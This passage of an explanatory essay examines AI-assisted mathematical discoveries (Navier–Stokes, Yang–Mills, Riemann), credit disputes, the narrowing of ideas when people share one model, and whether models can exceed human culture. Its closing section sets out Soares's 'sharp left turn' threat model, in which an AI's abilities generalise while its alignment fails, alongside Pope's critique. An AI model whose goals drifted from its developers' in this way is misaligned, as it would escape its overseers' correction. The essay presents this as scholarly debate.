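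| 8 September | OpenAI announces the Navier–Stokes result |

The two announcements came only twelve hours apart because a rumour about one project had prompted the other. The rumour that Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved a Millennium Problem was false.

Even a vague or false report can be valuable to a rival. Suppose a lab sees a 1% chance that its model can solve a problem whose solution would be worth $100 million to the lab. A $5 million attempt is a bad bet, but it becomes a good one if a rumour raises the estimate to 10%, even though the rumour contains no mathematics. The cost in this case was of that order. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) quotes OpenAI executives as putting it in the "millions of dollars". Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, compares the situation to computer security, where attackers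 who hear that a program has a flaw can set agents to find it. An older example is Sequoyah, who created the Cherokee syllabary knowing little more than that writing was possible.

If a second team solves a problem after hearing a rumour that it is solvable, the timing of its solution is poor evidence that the field was ready for the discovery. Hearing the rumour doesn't mean that the team got its solution from the first team. To establish that it did, one has to examine the method and the data.

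### Whether the method leaked

Sébastien Bubeck, who led OpenAI's side of the discussions with Buckmaster, said the company's Euler proof used totally different methods from the pair's. But Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to theirs. Buckmaster found this suspicious, because almost nobody he knew of was trying to solve the problem with a smooth force, and a model given only the problem statement seemed unlikely to choose that route within days. According to Scientific American, he alleged that rumours of the method itself had reached OpenAI.

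The similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because two teams that start from the same papers and need the same missing step will probably produce similar proofs even if neither has seen the other's work. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers were public, and the agents could read stored web pages. The official problem statement lists the smooth-force version as one way to win, and OpenAI says it assigned every version to some group. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official problem statement, told Quanta Magazine that the heroes of the story were Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

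Whether the model learned from the pair's data is harder to settle. Buckmaster and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex, an OpenAI product, throughout the project. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication and that nobody looked up specific user data. It "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but thinks this unlikely. Willison objects that AI companies never explain what improving a model with user data involves. If a model did learn even a hint of the missing step this way, it could have happened without any researcher or agent seeing the drafts and without anyone at OpenAI knowing.

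OpenAI could test this by retraining the model without anything the pair had typed and repeating the search. Success would show that the drafts were unnecessary, but failure would be weaker evidence that they were needed, since the original search might have succeeded partly by luck.

On the public evidence, the two efforts were not independent in timing and used the same published method. The evidence does not settle whether they found the missing step independently. They also reached different theorems. Buckmaster and Alpöge have priority for the Euler equations with a smooth force, as OpenAI accepts, and OpenAI has priority for the Navier–Stokes equations with a smooth force. The two results count as a doublet only if the discovery is described broadly, as making the layered construction work with a smooth force.

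The two sides also disagree about their private conversations. *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* (TNW) reports Bubeck's account that he was trying to coordinate the releases, and notes that TNW has not verified either version.

### What the computer verified

The Lean check of the result from OpenAI's system does not guarantee that the written proof is correct. In October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the Lean code with the written proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) argues that the code is not a faithful translation, because the written version sometimes claims more than the code proves, as in an estimate in Lemma 8.6.

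The gap probably doesn't threaten the result. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Two proofs would complicate the history, because the one people can read and compare with Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers may not be the one the computer verified. The Clay Institute will take longer to decide, because a solution must appear in an approved outlet, survive at least two years of scrutiny and gain broad acceptance, according to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*. OpenAI says it won't claim the prize.

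On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster released a 79-page paper claiming that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down with no outside force. This would be a stronger result than OpenAI's, but Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that the proof depends on a numerical certificate the pair had not yet released. By then, the pair and OpenAI seem to have influenced each other. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Alpöge as writing that OpenAI's earlier work had shown him that Navier–Stokes "was going to fall".

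### Old programmes, finished by machine

On two more Millennium Problems, AI systems completed work that people had begun decades earlier. Yang–Mills theory describes three of the four fundamental forces, and physicists use it constantly, but nobody had proved that its equations make mathematical sense without approximations. OpenAI announced such a proof on 26 October, and a committee of five physicists convened by the company accepted it on 10 November. The committee checked that the Lean code states the right problem, but said it did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written version, which OpenAI had not released.

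Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the proof builds on techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, saw no obvious obstacle in Balaban's programme except that it was very complicated. He thinks ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. If he is right, the components had been available for some forty years but the labour had not, which fits Weitzman's view that people's capacity to work through combinations limits progress. For the other half of the problem, which concerns the masses of the theory's particles, Witten sees no earlier work to build on and expects a long wait.

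On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, which says in effect that prime numbers are spread as evenly along the number line as they could be. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov's proof uses a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced that technique with a chain of mathematical transformations. Claude worked out steps that Alpöge admits he has not yet mastered, including how long the chain had to be.

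Levent Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean code but no proof in ordinary mathematical prose. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof within about a day. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein did a separate check and also found no errors, according to his *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

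A Lean proof is an unusually complete record of its components, because the code must contain or import every result it uses. Rubinstein has begun to list the published results used in this proof. The list could show which parts Alpöge and Claude took from earlier work and which they added, a distinction historians can seldom make for a human discovery. It would not explain how they found the combination. Rubinstein's check shows that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, but describing the proof as a recombination of axioms is as uninformative as describing an adder as a recombination of NAND gates.

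Within hours of Alpöge's proof, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted online a 940-page draft of a rival proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had worked on the problem for about twelve years without AI. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* explains that Masullo and his former adviser had planned another year of work but released the draft early because of the news of Alpöge's proof. TechRadar's *Claude may have solved a $1 million math problem* calls the arrival of two approaches on the same day extraordinary, but the shared date is a consequence of the first announcement.

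Masullo's draft may not be a second discovery. On page 522 he had left himself a note to state and prove the main theorems about where the zeros lie, and readers using AI models reported problems with the argument within about eight hours. If he can repair it, the Riemann Hypothesis will be a doublet, with one proof produced without a language model. If Alpöge had announced a year later and Masullo had finished on schedule, historians would have had a much clearer test of who could solve the problem without help.

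### An enzyme system and shared findings

Outside mathematics, it's harder to establish what counts as the same find. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. In reply, researchers in Copenhagen said they had studied the system for four years and had shared their findings with Claude, according to the New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

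If both statements are true, at least part of the discovery existed before Anthropic's announcement, and the model's developer may have had access to it. But sharing findings in a conversation doesn't by itself put them into a model. Someone would have to show that the conversations entered the training data, or reached the people or agents who ran the search, before the search took place.

Repeating the search gives only limited evidence of whether information leaked. If one run in ten would find the system without a leak, ten repeats will all fail 35% of the time. Repeated failure would make a leak more plausible, but it would also be normal for a search that depends on luck.

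### One model, two teams

Nobody alleges a leak in the quantum cryptography case. The Decoder's *Two teams solved the same quantum crypto problem using GPT-5.6* reports that Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, and the professors Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai submitted solutions to the same open problem three hours apart. The problem concerned unclonable encryption, which hides a message in a quantum state so that an eavesdropper can't turn one copy into two that both reveal the message later. Both teams used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra but took different approaches, and they were considering merging their papers.

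The people were independent by the usual test, but Price and Simonton's arithmetic also assumes that one discoverer's success makes another's no more likely, which isn't true when they share a model. Suppose ten teams try the same set of problems, and each team has a 5% chance of solving any given one. If they work separately, about 40% of the problems get solved, and about a fifth of those solutions are multiples. If all ten instead use one model, which can solve 5% of the problems for anyone who asks, the average number of solvers per problem is still 0.5, but 95% of problems have none and the rest have ten.

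Real cases, such as the two approaches to unclonable encryption, fall between these extremes, because a model can give different answers to the same question and people ask it different things. Even so, when several solutions to a problem come from one model, they are better evidence of how many people asked than of how many minds could have found the answer. Ananth says the first thing to do with any open problem is now "to see if GPT solves it", so a lot of people do ask.

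Such clusters fit the prediction that multiples follow the arrival of the last necessary component. A new model can be that component, and it reaches thousands of researchers on the same day. The clusters also support the duplication claim for these problems, since another user could plausibly have solved them in either team's place. But neither team's success shows that separate people with the same inherited knowledge would reach the same result without the model.

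### Whether shared models narrow the range of ideas

The arithmetic for ten teams also implies a loss, because teams using separate methods solved eight times as many problems as teams sharing one model. Several experiments have tested whether people's ideas lose variety in a similar way.

*ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2025) re-examines an experiment in which people invented a toy that uses a brick and a fan. Among those who had used ChatGPT, 94% of the ideas overlapped with someone else's, and nine people gave their toy the same name, "Build-a-Breeze Castle". *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an experiment in which some writers of very short stories received ideas from a model. Readers rated those stories as more creative, which gave each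 writer a good reason to use the model, but the stories were also more like one another.

AI systems also repeat earlier ideas when they propose research. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto had a model produce 4,000 ideas on each of several topics in language processing, and only about 200 per topic were not duplicates. Reviewers still rated the best ones as more novel than experts' ideas, but they may have been too generous. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Gupta and Pruthi asked experts to look for earlier sources and found that 24% of 50 AI-written research proposals copied or closely paraphrased existing methods. People asked only whether an idea seems new will fail to recognise many old ones, as OpenAI did with the Erdős problems.

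These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and most gave people a single model and a short task. Using models from different companies may not restore much variety, because *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found that their answers to open-ended questions were often very similar.

In the largest study, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but the range of topics in AI-assisted research was nearly 5% narrower. Most of the AI-assisted papers used older machine-learning tools rather than chatbots, so the narrowing can't come mainly from chatbots suggesting the same ideas. It probably happens because scientists use AI where there is plenty of data, so more of them work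 on the same subjects.

How people organise the work may matter more than how many use the same model. OpenAI ran thousands of copies of one model on Navier–Stokes, but it told groups of them to explore different approaches and combined their insights only after some time. This resembles Derex and Boyd's experiment, in which partly connected groups found the most complex remedies. When university researchers each give the same model the latest open problem, nobody assigns them different approaches.

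## Whether AI trained on human culture can go beyond it

People who share a model may end up with the same ideas, but those ideas could still be new to humanity. Some researchers doubt this, because the model learned from what people had already written. Their strongest conclusion is the ceiling claim, that a system trained on human culture can't get beyond what that culture contains or implies. The argument has three premises:

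1. A language model gets all its knowledge from human culture.
2. A system can produce only what its training material contains or implies.
3. Important discoveries go beyond what existing culture contains or implies.

If all of them are true, language models can't make important discoveries.

The claim that a model cannot go beyond what its training texts imply depends on what "imply" covers. The axioms of mathematics imply every theorem that anyone will ever prove from them, just as the rules of chess determine the best opening move even though nobody knows which one it is. If consequences like these count, a model could solve every open problem in mathematics without going beyond what its texts imply. If the claim is that a model can only repeat what its texts state, a single new proof refutes it, and models have already produced several. The version worth arguing about lies between these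 two and holds that people can get some things from their culture and their observations that a model with the same texts could not.

### Models as cultural technology

The psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues defend a moderate version. They describe large models as cultural technologies, like writing, printing and libraries, which give people access to what others know. In 2023 Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Gopnik contrasted imitation, which passes on existing knowledge, with innovation, which requires discovering something new about the world.

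One test was to choose an object for drawing a circle without a compass. The choices included a ruler, which belongs with compasses but doesn't help, and a teapot with a round base to trace around. Young children and adults mostly chose the useful object. Language models were about as good as people at saying which objects belong together, but worse at choosing the useful one.

This is evidence of a weakness in the models of 2023, but not of a permanent limit, since the better models chose correctly fairly often. The paper's title ends with "(Yet)", so Yiu and colleagues weren't claiming a permanent limit either. The comparison with a library is also imperfect, because a model might connect findings that a library can only store, such as the two halves of Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's disease.

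### The Wright brothers

In 2024 the management scholars Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg made the stronger argument that a language model's beliefs follow the weight of its data, whereas people can hold a belief that the data don't yet support and then look for evidence. One of their main examples is the aeroplane. Lord Kelvin had said that he had no faith in any kind of flight except ballooning. In October 1903, ten weeks before Wilbur and Orville Wright flew, the *New York Times* guessed that a working flying machine might take between one and ten million years. A model trained on the texts of 1902 would presumably have reproduced Kelvin's view.

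The Wrights' belief also led them to data that nobody had. Engineers of the time calculated the lift of a wing as

*L* = *k* *S* *V*² *C*

where *S* is the wing's area, *V* is its speed through the air, *C* depends on its shape and angle, and *k* is a constant for the pressure of air. The usual value of *k* was 0.005, in pounds, square feet and miles per hour. The Wrights' gliders produced much less lift than this predicted, and their own measurements gave a *k* of about 0.0033, which reduces the lift of any wing by a third. In late 1901 they built a wind tunnel and tested model wings of many shapes to get better values of *C*.

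The Wright brothers had evidence for their belief in flight. Birds fly, and Otto Lilienthal had made about two thousand glides before he died in a crash in 1896. Wilbur wrote to the Smithsonian Institution in 1899 to ask what to read. A model trained on the same texts would have learned from Lilienthal as well as from Kelvin.

Felin and Holweg also chose a belief that turned out to be right. Inventors of perpetual motion machines had beliefs that went beyond the data too, and we would need to know how often such beliefs turn out to be right before treating them as an advantage. People can also test a hypothesis without believing it. An engineer who gives flight a 2% chance may still think it worth a summer's work, and OpenAI started its agents on every open Millennium Problem without expecting the agents to solve them all.

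The argument is still correct that somebody must choose which unlikely ideas to test, and that the Wrights needed measurements that no text contained. A model without instruments couldn't have made those measurements, which is a reason to give it a wind tunnel but doesn't suggest that it would fail with one.

### Two formal limits

Two papers from 2026 try to express the limit mathematically. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) start from facts that appear exactly once in a training set, which they call monofacts. If many facts in a sample appear only once, the sample has probably missed many others. The statistician I. J. Good published an estimate based on this idea in 1953. The chance that the next fact drawn is new is roughly the number of facts seen once divided by the number of draws so far.

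Price's lottery is a good check on the estimate. When a thousand men each grab one of a thousand apples at random, exactly one man grabs each of about 368 apples. The estimate therefore gives the next man about a 37% chance of grabbing an untouched apple, which is correct because about 368 apples remain untouched. Historians couldn't use this method to count missed discoveries, since lists of multiples leave out discoveries made only once.

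In the theory, a discovery is a true statement that is missing from the training set. Uzunoglu and colleagues suppose that some of the missing statements form a frontier of reasonable guesses, each with a chance between *α* and *β* of being true. The probability that any one output is a discovery is then at most about

*β*(*μ* + *ε*)

where *μ* is the share of monofacts and *ε* measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. A further term becomes negligible for large training sets. With *β* = 0.5, *μ* = 0.4 and *ε* = 0.1, no more than a quarter of the outputs can be discoveries. The theory also links discoveries to errors. If every guess on the frontier has an even chance of being true, the model will produce one falsehood for each discovery.

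This limits the share of outputs that are discoveries, but more attempts can still produce more of them. If one output in a thousand is a discovery, a thousand independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one, which a reliable checker could then pick out. The proof assumes that the training data alone determine the model's output, so it doesn't cover systems that learn from a proof checker or from the results of their own experiments. The theory also assumes that the training set contains no false statements, which isn't true of human culture.

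Some experiments offer encouraging evidence that models can go beyond their training data. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained two open models on a November 2024 version of a materials database. They then gave the models the chemical elements, desired properties and partial crystal descriptions of materials added by September 2025, and asked for their formulas. The models got more formulas exactly right when more sets of elements appeared only once in training, even when the number of distinct sets stayed fixed. Performance on a DNA-editing task also improved with more examples that appeared only once.

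Models trained on older data did much better with sixteen attempts than with one. The researchers counted a success if any of the sixteen was right, which is equivalent to having a perfect checker choose among the attempts. The tasks were narrow and had known answers, but the models did find results that came after their training data.

Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, reach a much stronger conclusion. They hold that a language model can't reliably do a task if it requires any of these:

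- going outside the range of the training examples;
- causal reasoning that the texts don't encode;
- information from after the training cutoff.

They define the range of the examples as their convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. If the examples are numbers, the smallest being 2 and the largest 5, the hull is every number from 2 to 5, and estimating a value at 7 means going outside it.

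This definition doesn't separate ordinary tasks from novel ones. In 2021 Randall Balestriero, Jérôme Pesenti and Yann LeCun argued that when examples have more than about a hundred features, a new one almost never falls inside the hull of a realistic training set. This is true even of everyday pictures that image-recognition programs classify correctly, so being outside the hull can't be the reason a model fails. Kimuya and colleagues also assume the main point in dispute when they justify their definition by stating that a model can interpolate but can't extrapolate.

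Taken literally, the condition about time would rule out every new proof and the later materials in the other paper. Kimuya and colleagues could answer that a few successes don't make a model reliable, but an unreliable system can still make discoveries if something catches its failures.

The experiment compared real measurements from a short circuit, in which diodes limit the voltage, with data that a language model generated both with and without a full description of the procedure. Real measurements of voltage and current have separate errors, so the readings departed from Ohm's law by several thousandths of an ohm. The generated readings fitted it to within 10⁻¹⁶ ohms, about the size of a computer's rounding error. When given the full procedure, the model also put all its data below 0.3 volts, which is too low for the circuit to show the behaviour being studied.

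That is a good reason to distrust invented measurements. But a physicist who had never worked with the circuit couldn't have supplied its noise either, and the comparison doesn't show what a model could discover from the real readings.

### Recombination and testing

A common reply to the ceiling claim accepts that models inherit what they know, but adds that people do too:

1. People make discoveries by recombining inherited components and testing the results.
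2. A model trained on human texts has most of the same components.
3. Engineers can let a model test its results with a proof checker, a simulator or a laboratory.

If this is right, learning from culture sets no ceiling for models that it doesn't also set for people.

The premise that people make discoveries by joining existing components is doubtful for a few of the most important ones. Einstein's decision in 1907 to treat falling as a clue about the nature of gravity is hard to describe that way. The reply could still hold if a model can make such choices by some other means, which the Einstein test would examine. The premise that a model has the components also leaves out unwritten knowledge. Burke's party died near people who knew how to prepare nardoo safely, and a model trained on every book of 1860 might also have lacked that knowledge.

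AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from DeepMind, is one of the clearest examples of what testing can add. Researchers first trained it to predict the moves of strong human players, using about 30 million positions. They then had it play against versions of itself and made it more likely to choose moves that led to wins. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. In the second game it played a move that it calculated a human would choose about once in ten thousand times. Some commentators thought the move was a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win.

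In 2017 AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules alone, starting with random moves. Before each move it searched ahead, using a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who was winning. After each game the program adjusted the network to bring its suggestions closer to the moves chosen by search and its estimates closer to the actual result, which improved later searches. It played 4.9 million games in three days, which would take a person playing ten games a day more than 1,300 years. It then beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none. Its successor AlphaZero used the same method for chess and the Japanese game shogi, and overtook one of the strongest chess programs after about four hours of training.

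DeepMind also trained the same kind of network on human games, and it predicted human moves better but played worse. Pure imitation can therefore limit how well a system performs, and experience that the system generates for itself can remove that limit.

AlphaGo Zero also found many standard sequences of moves that people had developed over centuries, and later dropped some of them for others. It started with nothing from human players except the game, so these rediscoveries must come from the structure of Go.

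Go is an unusually favourable case because its exact rules let a program simulate any game perfectly, the final position settles who won, and each game takes very little compute. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, doubts that AI systems can become competent in a new domain without gathering data from it. In the comments on that essay, he adds that a system can teach itself only where it is better at judging its attempts than at making them. Proof checkers provide this advantage in mathematics, although they can't determine which theorems are worth proving.

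Elsewhere, testing may take most of the time. One commenter compares a researcher who designs an experiment in a week, with a 50% chance of success, to an AI system that needs one hour and succeeds 75% of the time. If the experiment takes three weeks to run, the AI system produces successes only about twice as fast as the researcher.

### People built the culture themselves

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains learn, thinks this debate overlooks how people created culture in the first place. Everything in a model's training data came from people, whose ancestors once had no language, science or machines, and no texts to learn from. People must therefore have some ability that learning from existing culture doesn't explain, and a model trained to imitate what they produced may not acquire it.

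Byrnes gives an example in the comments on Pope's essay. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them any new data. AlphaZero could improve in this way at its games, but Byrnes argued that language models in 2023 basically could not. A model might work out something useful during a conversation, but its parameters stayed the same.

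Developers can now train models on proofs that a computer has checked, which weakens the example. Byrnes answers that people built mathematics without such checkers. They could tell whether an idea made sense, and they got better at this with practice. Philosophy, strategy and business have no checker, so a system would need similar judgement to go far beyond people in those subjects.

Byrnes is right that copying alone can't have created culture. But we can't infer from the culture we have how much ability beyond copying it required. Billions of people took hundreds of thousands of years to build it, and for most of that time very little changed. A modest tendency to notice and keep improvements might have been enough, just as the wheels in Derex's experiment got faster without anyone understanding why. People could also test their ideas on the world, which a model in a sealed data centre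 can't do.

Models might also accumulate knowledge without any single model continuing to learn. A developer could collect what a million copies of a model found out in a week and train the next model on it, much as one generation teaches another. A person or an automated system would still have to choose which findings were worth keeping.

Commenters on Byrnes's *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026) dispute his view of what counts as learning. One argues that a system able to fill a database with a thousand new textbooks would be learning, even if Byrnes didn't call it real learning. Byrnes doubts that such notes can replace changes to the model itself, because no ten-minute briefing could give someone a deep understanding of chemistry.

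People in the industry disagree about how hard continual learning will be to achieve. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, regard its absence as a major obstacle. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks it may be easier than it looks, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Byrnes expects AI systems to learn this way eventually, so his argument concerns what current models lack and doesn't support a permanent limit.

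### Whether AI will repeat the human leap

The origin of human ability also matters in a dispute about the dangers of AI. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares expects some system to become able, rather suddenly, to master fields far from its training, such as bioengineering. He also expects that its alignment, the extent to which it does what its developers intend, will fail to carry over. He calls the two together the "sharp left turn".

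Soares's central analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants, and it eventually produced people who could land on the Moon, though no ancestor had been selected for rocketry. But people did not come to want as many descendants as possible, and they invented contraception. Soares argues that abilities and goals develop differently because good reasoning follows much the same rules in every field, so many kinds of training push a system towards it. Nothing as strong pushes the system's goals towards those of its developers.

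Pope thinks Soares's analogy misidentifies the cause of the human leap. In other animals, almost everything an individual learns dies with it. He estimates that a human brain makes at least 1.2 billion small updates in a twenty-year generation, while natural selection makes one. If only a ten-thousandth of what people learn reaches the next generation, culture still advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes. He concludes that people leapt ahead because their knowledge began to accumulate, not because their brains suddenly improved. AI models already receive that accumulated knowledge in training, so Pope sees no comparable untapped source of progress for them.

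A simple calculation supports his point about AI training. Suppose that each new model uses ten times as much computation as the one before. All the earlier models together then used

1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 + … = 1/9

as much as the newest. Even if the newest model could inherit everything that the others had learned, this would be worth about 11% more computation, which is tiny compared with a factor of 100,000.

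The Polar Inuit's failure to reinvent the kayak fits Pope's account of people, since their brains hadn't changed. But his figure of 100,000 is very rough, because an update in a brain and a change in a population's genes aren't comparable units. His account also doesn't explain when rapid progress began. People handed down handaxes for more than a million years with little improvement, so handing down knowledge wasn't enough for rapid progress. Many other animals also learn from their elders. Pope answers that what they pass on soon stops growing, which seems right but doesn't explain why human knowledge kept growing. Better brains are an obvious candidate for the explanation.

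A commenter on Pope's essay suggests that a model might cross a threshold of understanding beyond which everything it has read becomes much more useful. The commenter guesses that copies of themselves at age 12, given the whole internet and a thousand years, would produce little of value, while copies at 19 might produce something valuable. Pope's history doesn't rule out such a jump after a system has absorbed human culture.

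Pope goes further and argues that once we know what caused the human leap, and that AI development lacks this cause, evolution provides no evidence about AI. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would force us to discard almost every argument from past cases. Pope's reasoning would be sound if we fully understood the cause, but the million years of handaxes suggest that we don't.

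He does accept that AI could advance quickly in two other ways, by speeding up AI research or by gathering its own training data much faster than human scientists do. He expects both to be less abrupt than the human leap and easier to study in advance, but he considers self-chosen training data riskier because it could move a system's values away from human ones.

The positions differ in what they assume about human invention, and none of the assumptions settles the matter by itself.

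| Position | What it assumes about people | What would still be open |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling claim | Important discoveries need a step that neither culture nor testing supplies | Whether machines could take that step too |
| Reply from recombination | People recombine what they inherit and test the results | Whether models can choose and test as well as people |
| Byrnes | People have an ability that let them create culture | Whether models lack it, and for how long |
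| Soares | Better general reasoning caused the human leap | Whether an AI system's goals would fail to carry over |
| Pope | Accumulating culture caused the human leap | Whether AI could jump for other reasons |

If Pope is right about prehistory, Soares loses his best example of a sudden jump but keeps his argument that training corrects reasoning better than it corrects goals. Even if Soares is right that better brains caused the leap, AI could improve gradually, because developers can build and test many models of intermediate ability, whereas no intermediate human species survives.

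Pope proposes a more direct test, in which researchers would apply an alignment method and a capability advance to the same model and measure whether the advance makes the method less effective. He expects most combinations to work well together. Good results wouldn't reassure Soares, however, because he expects alignment to look fine until the jump has happened.
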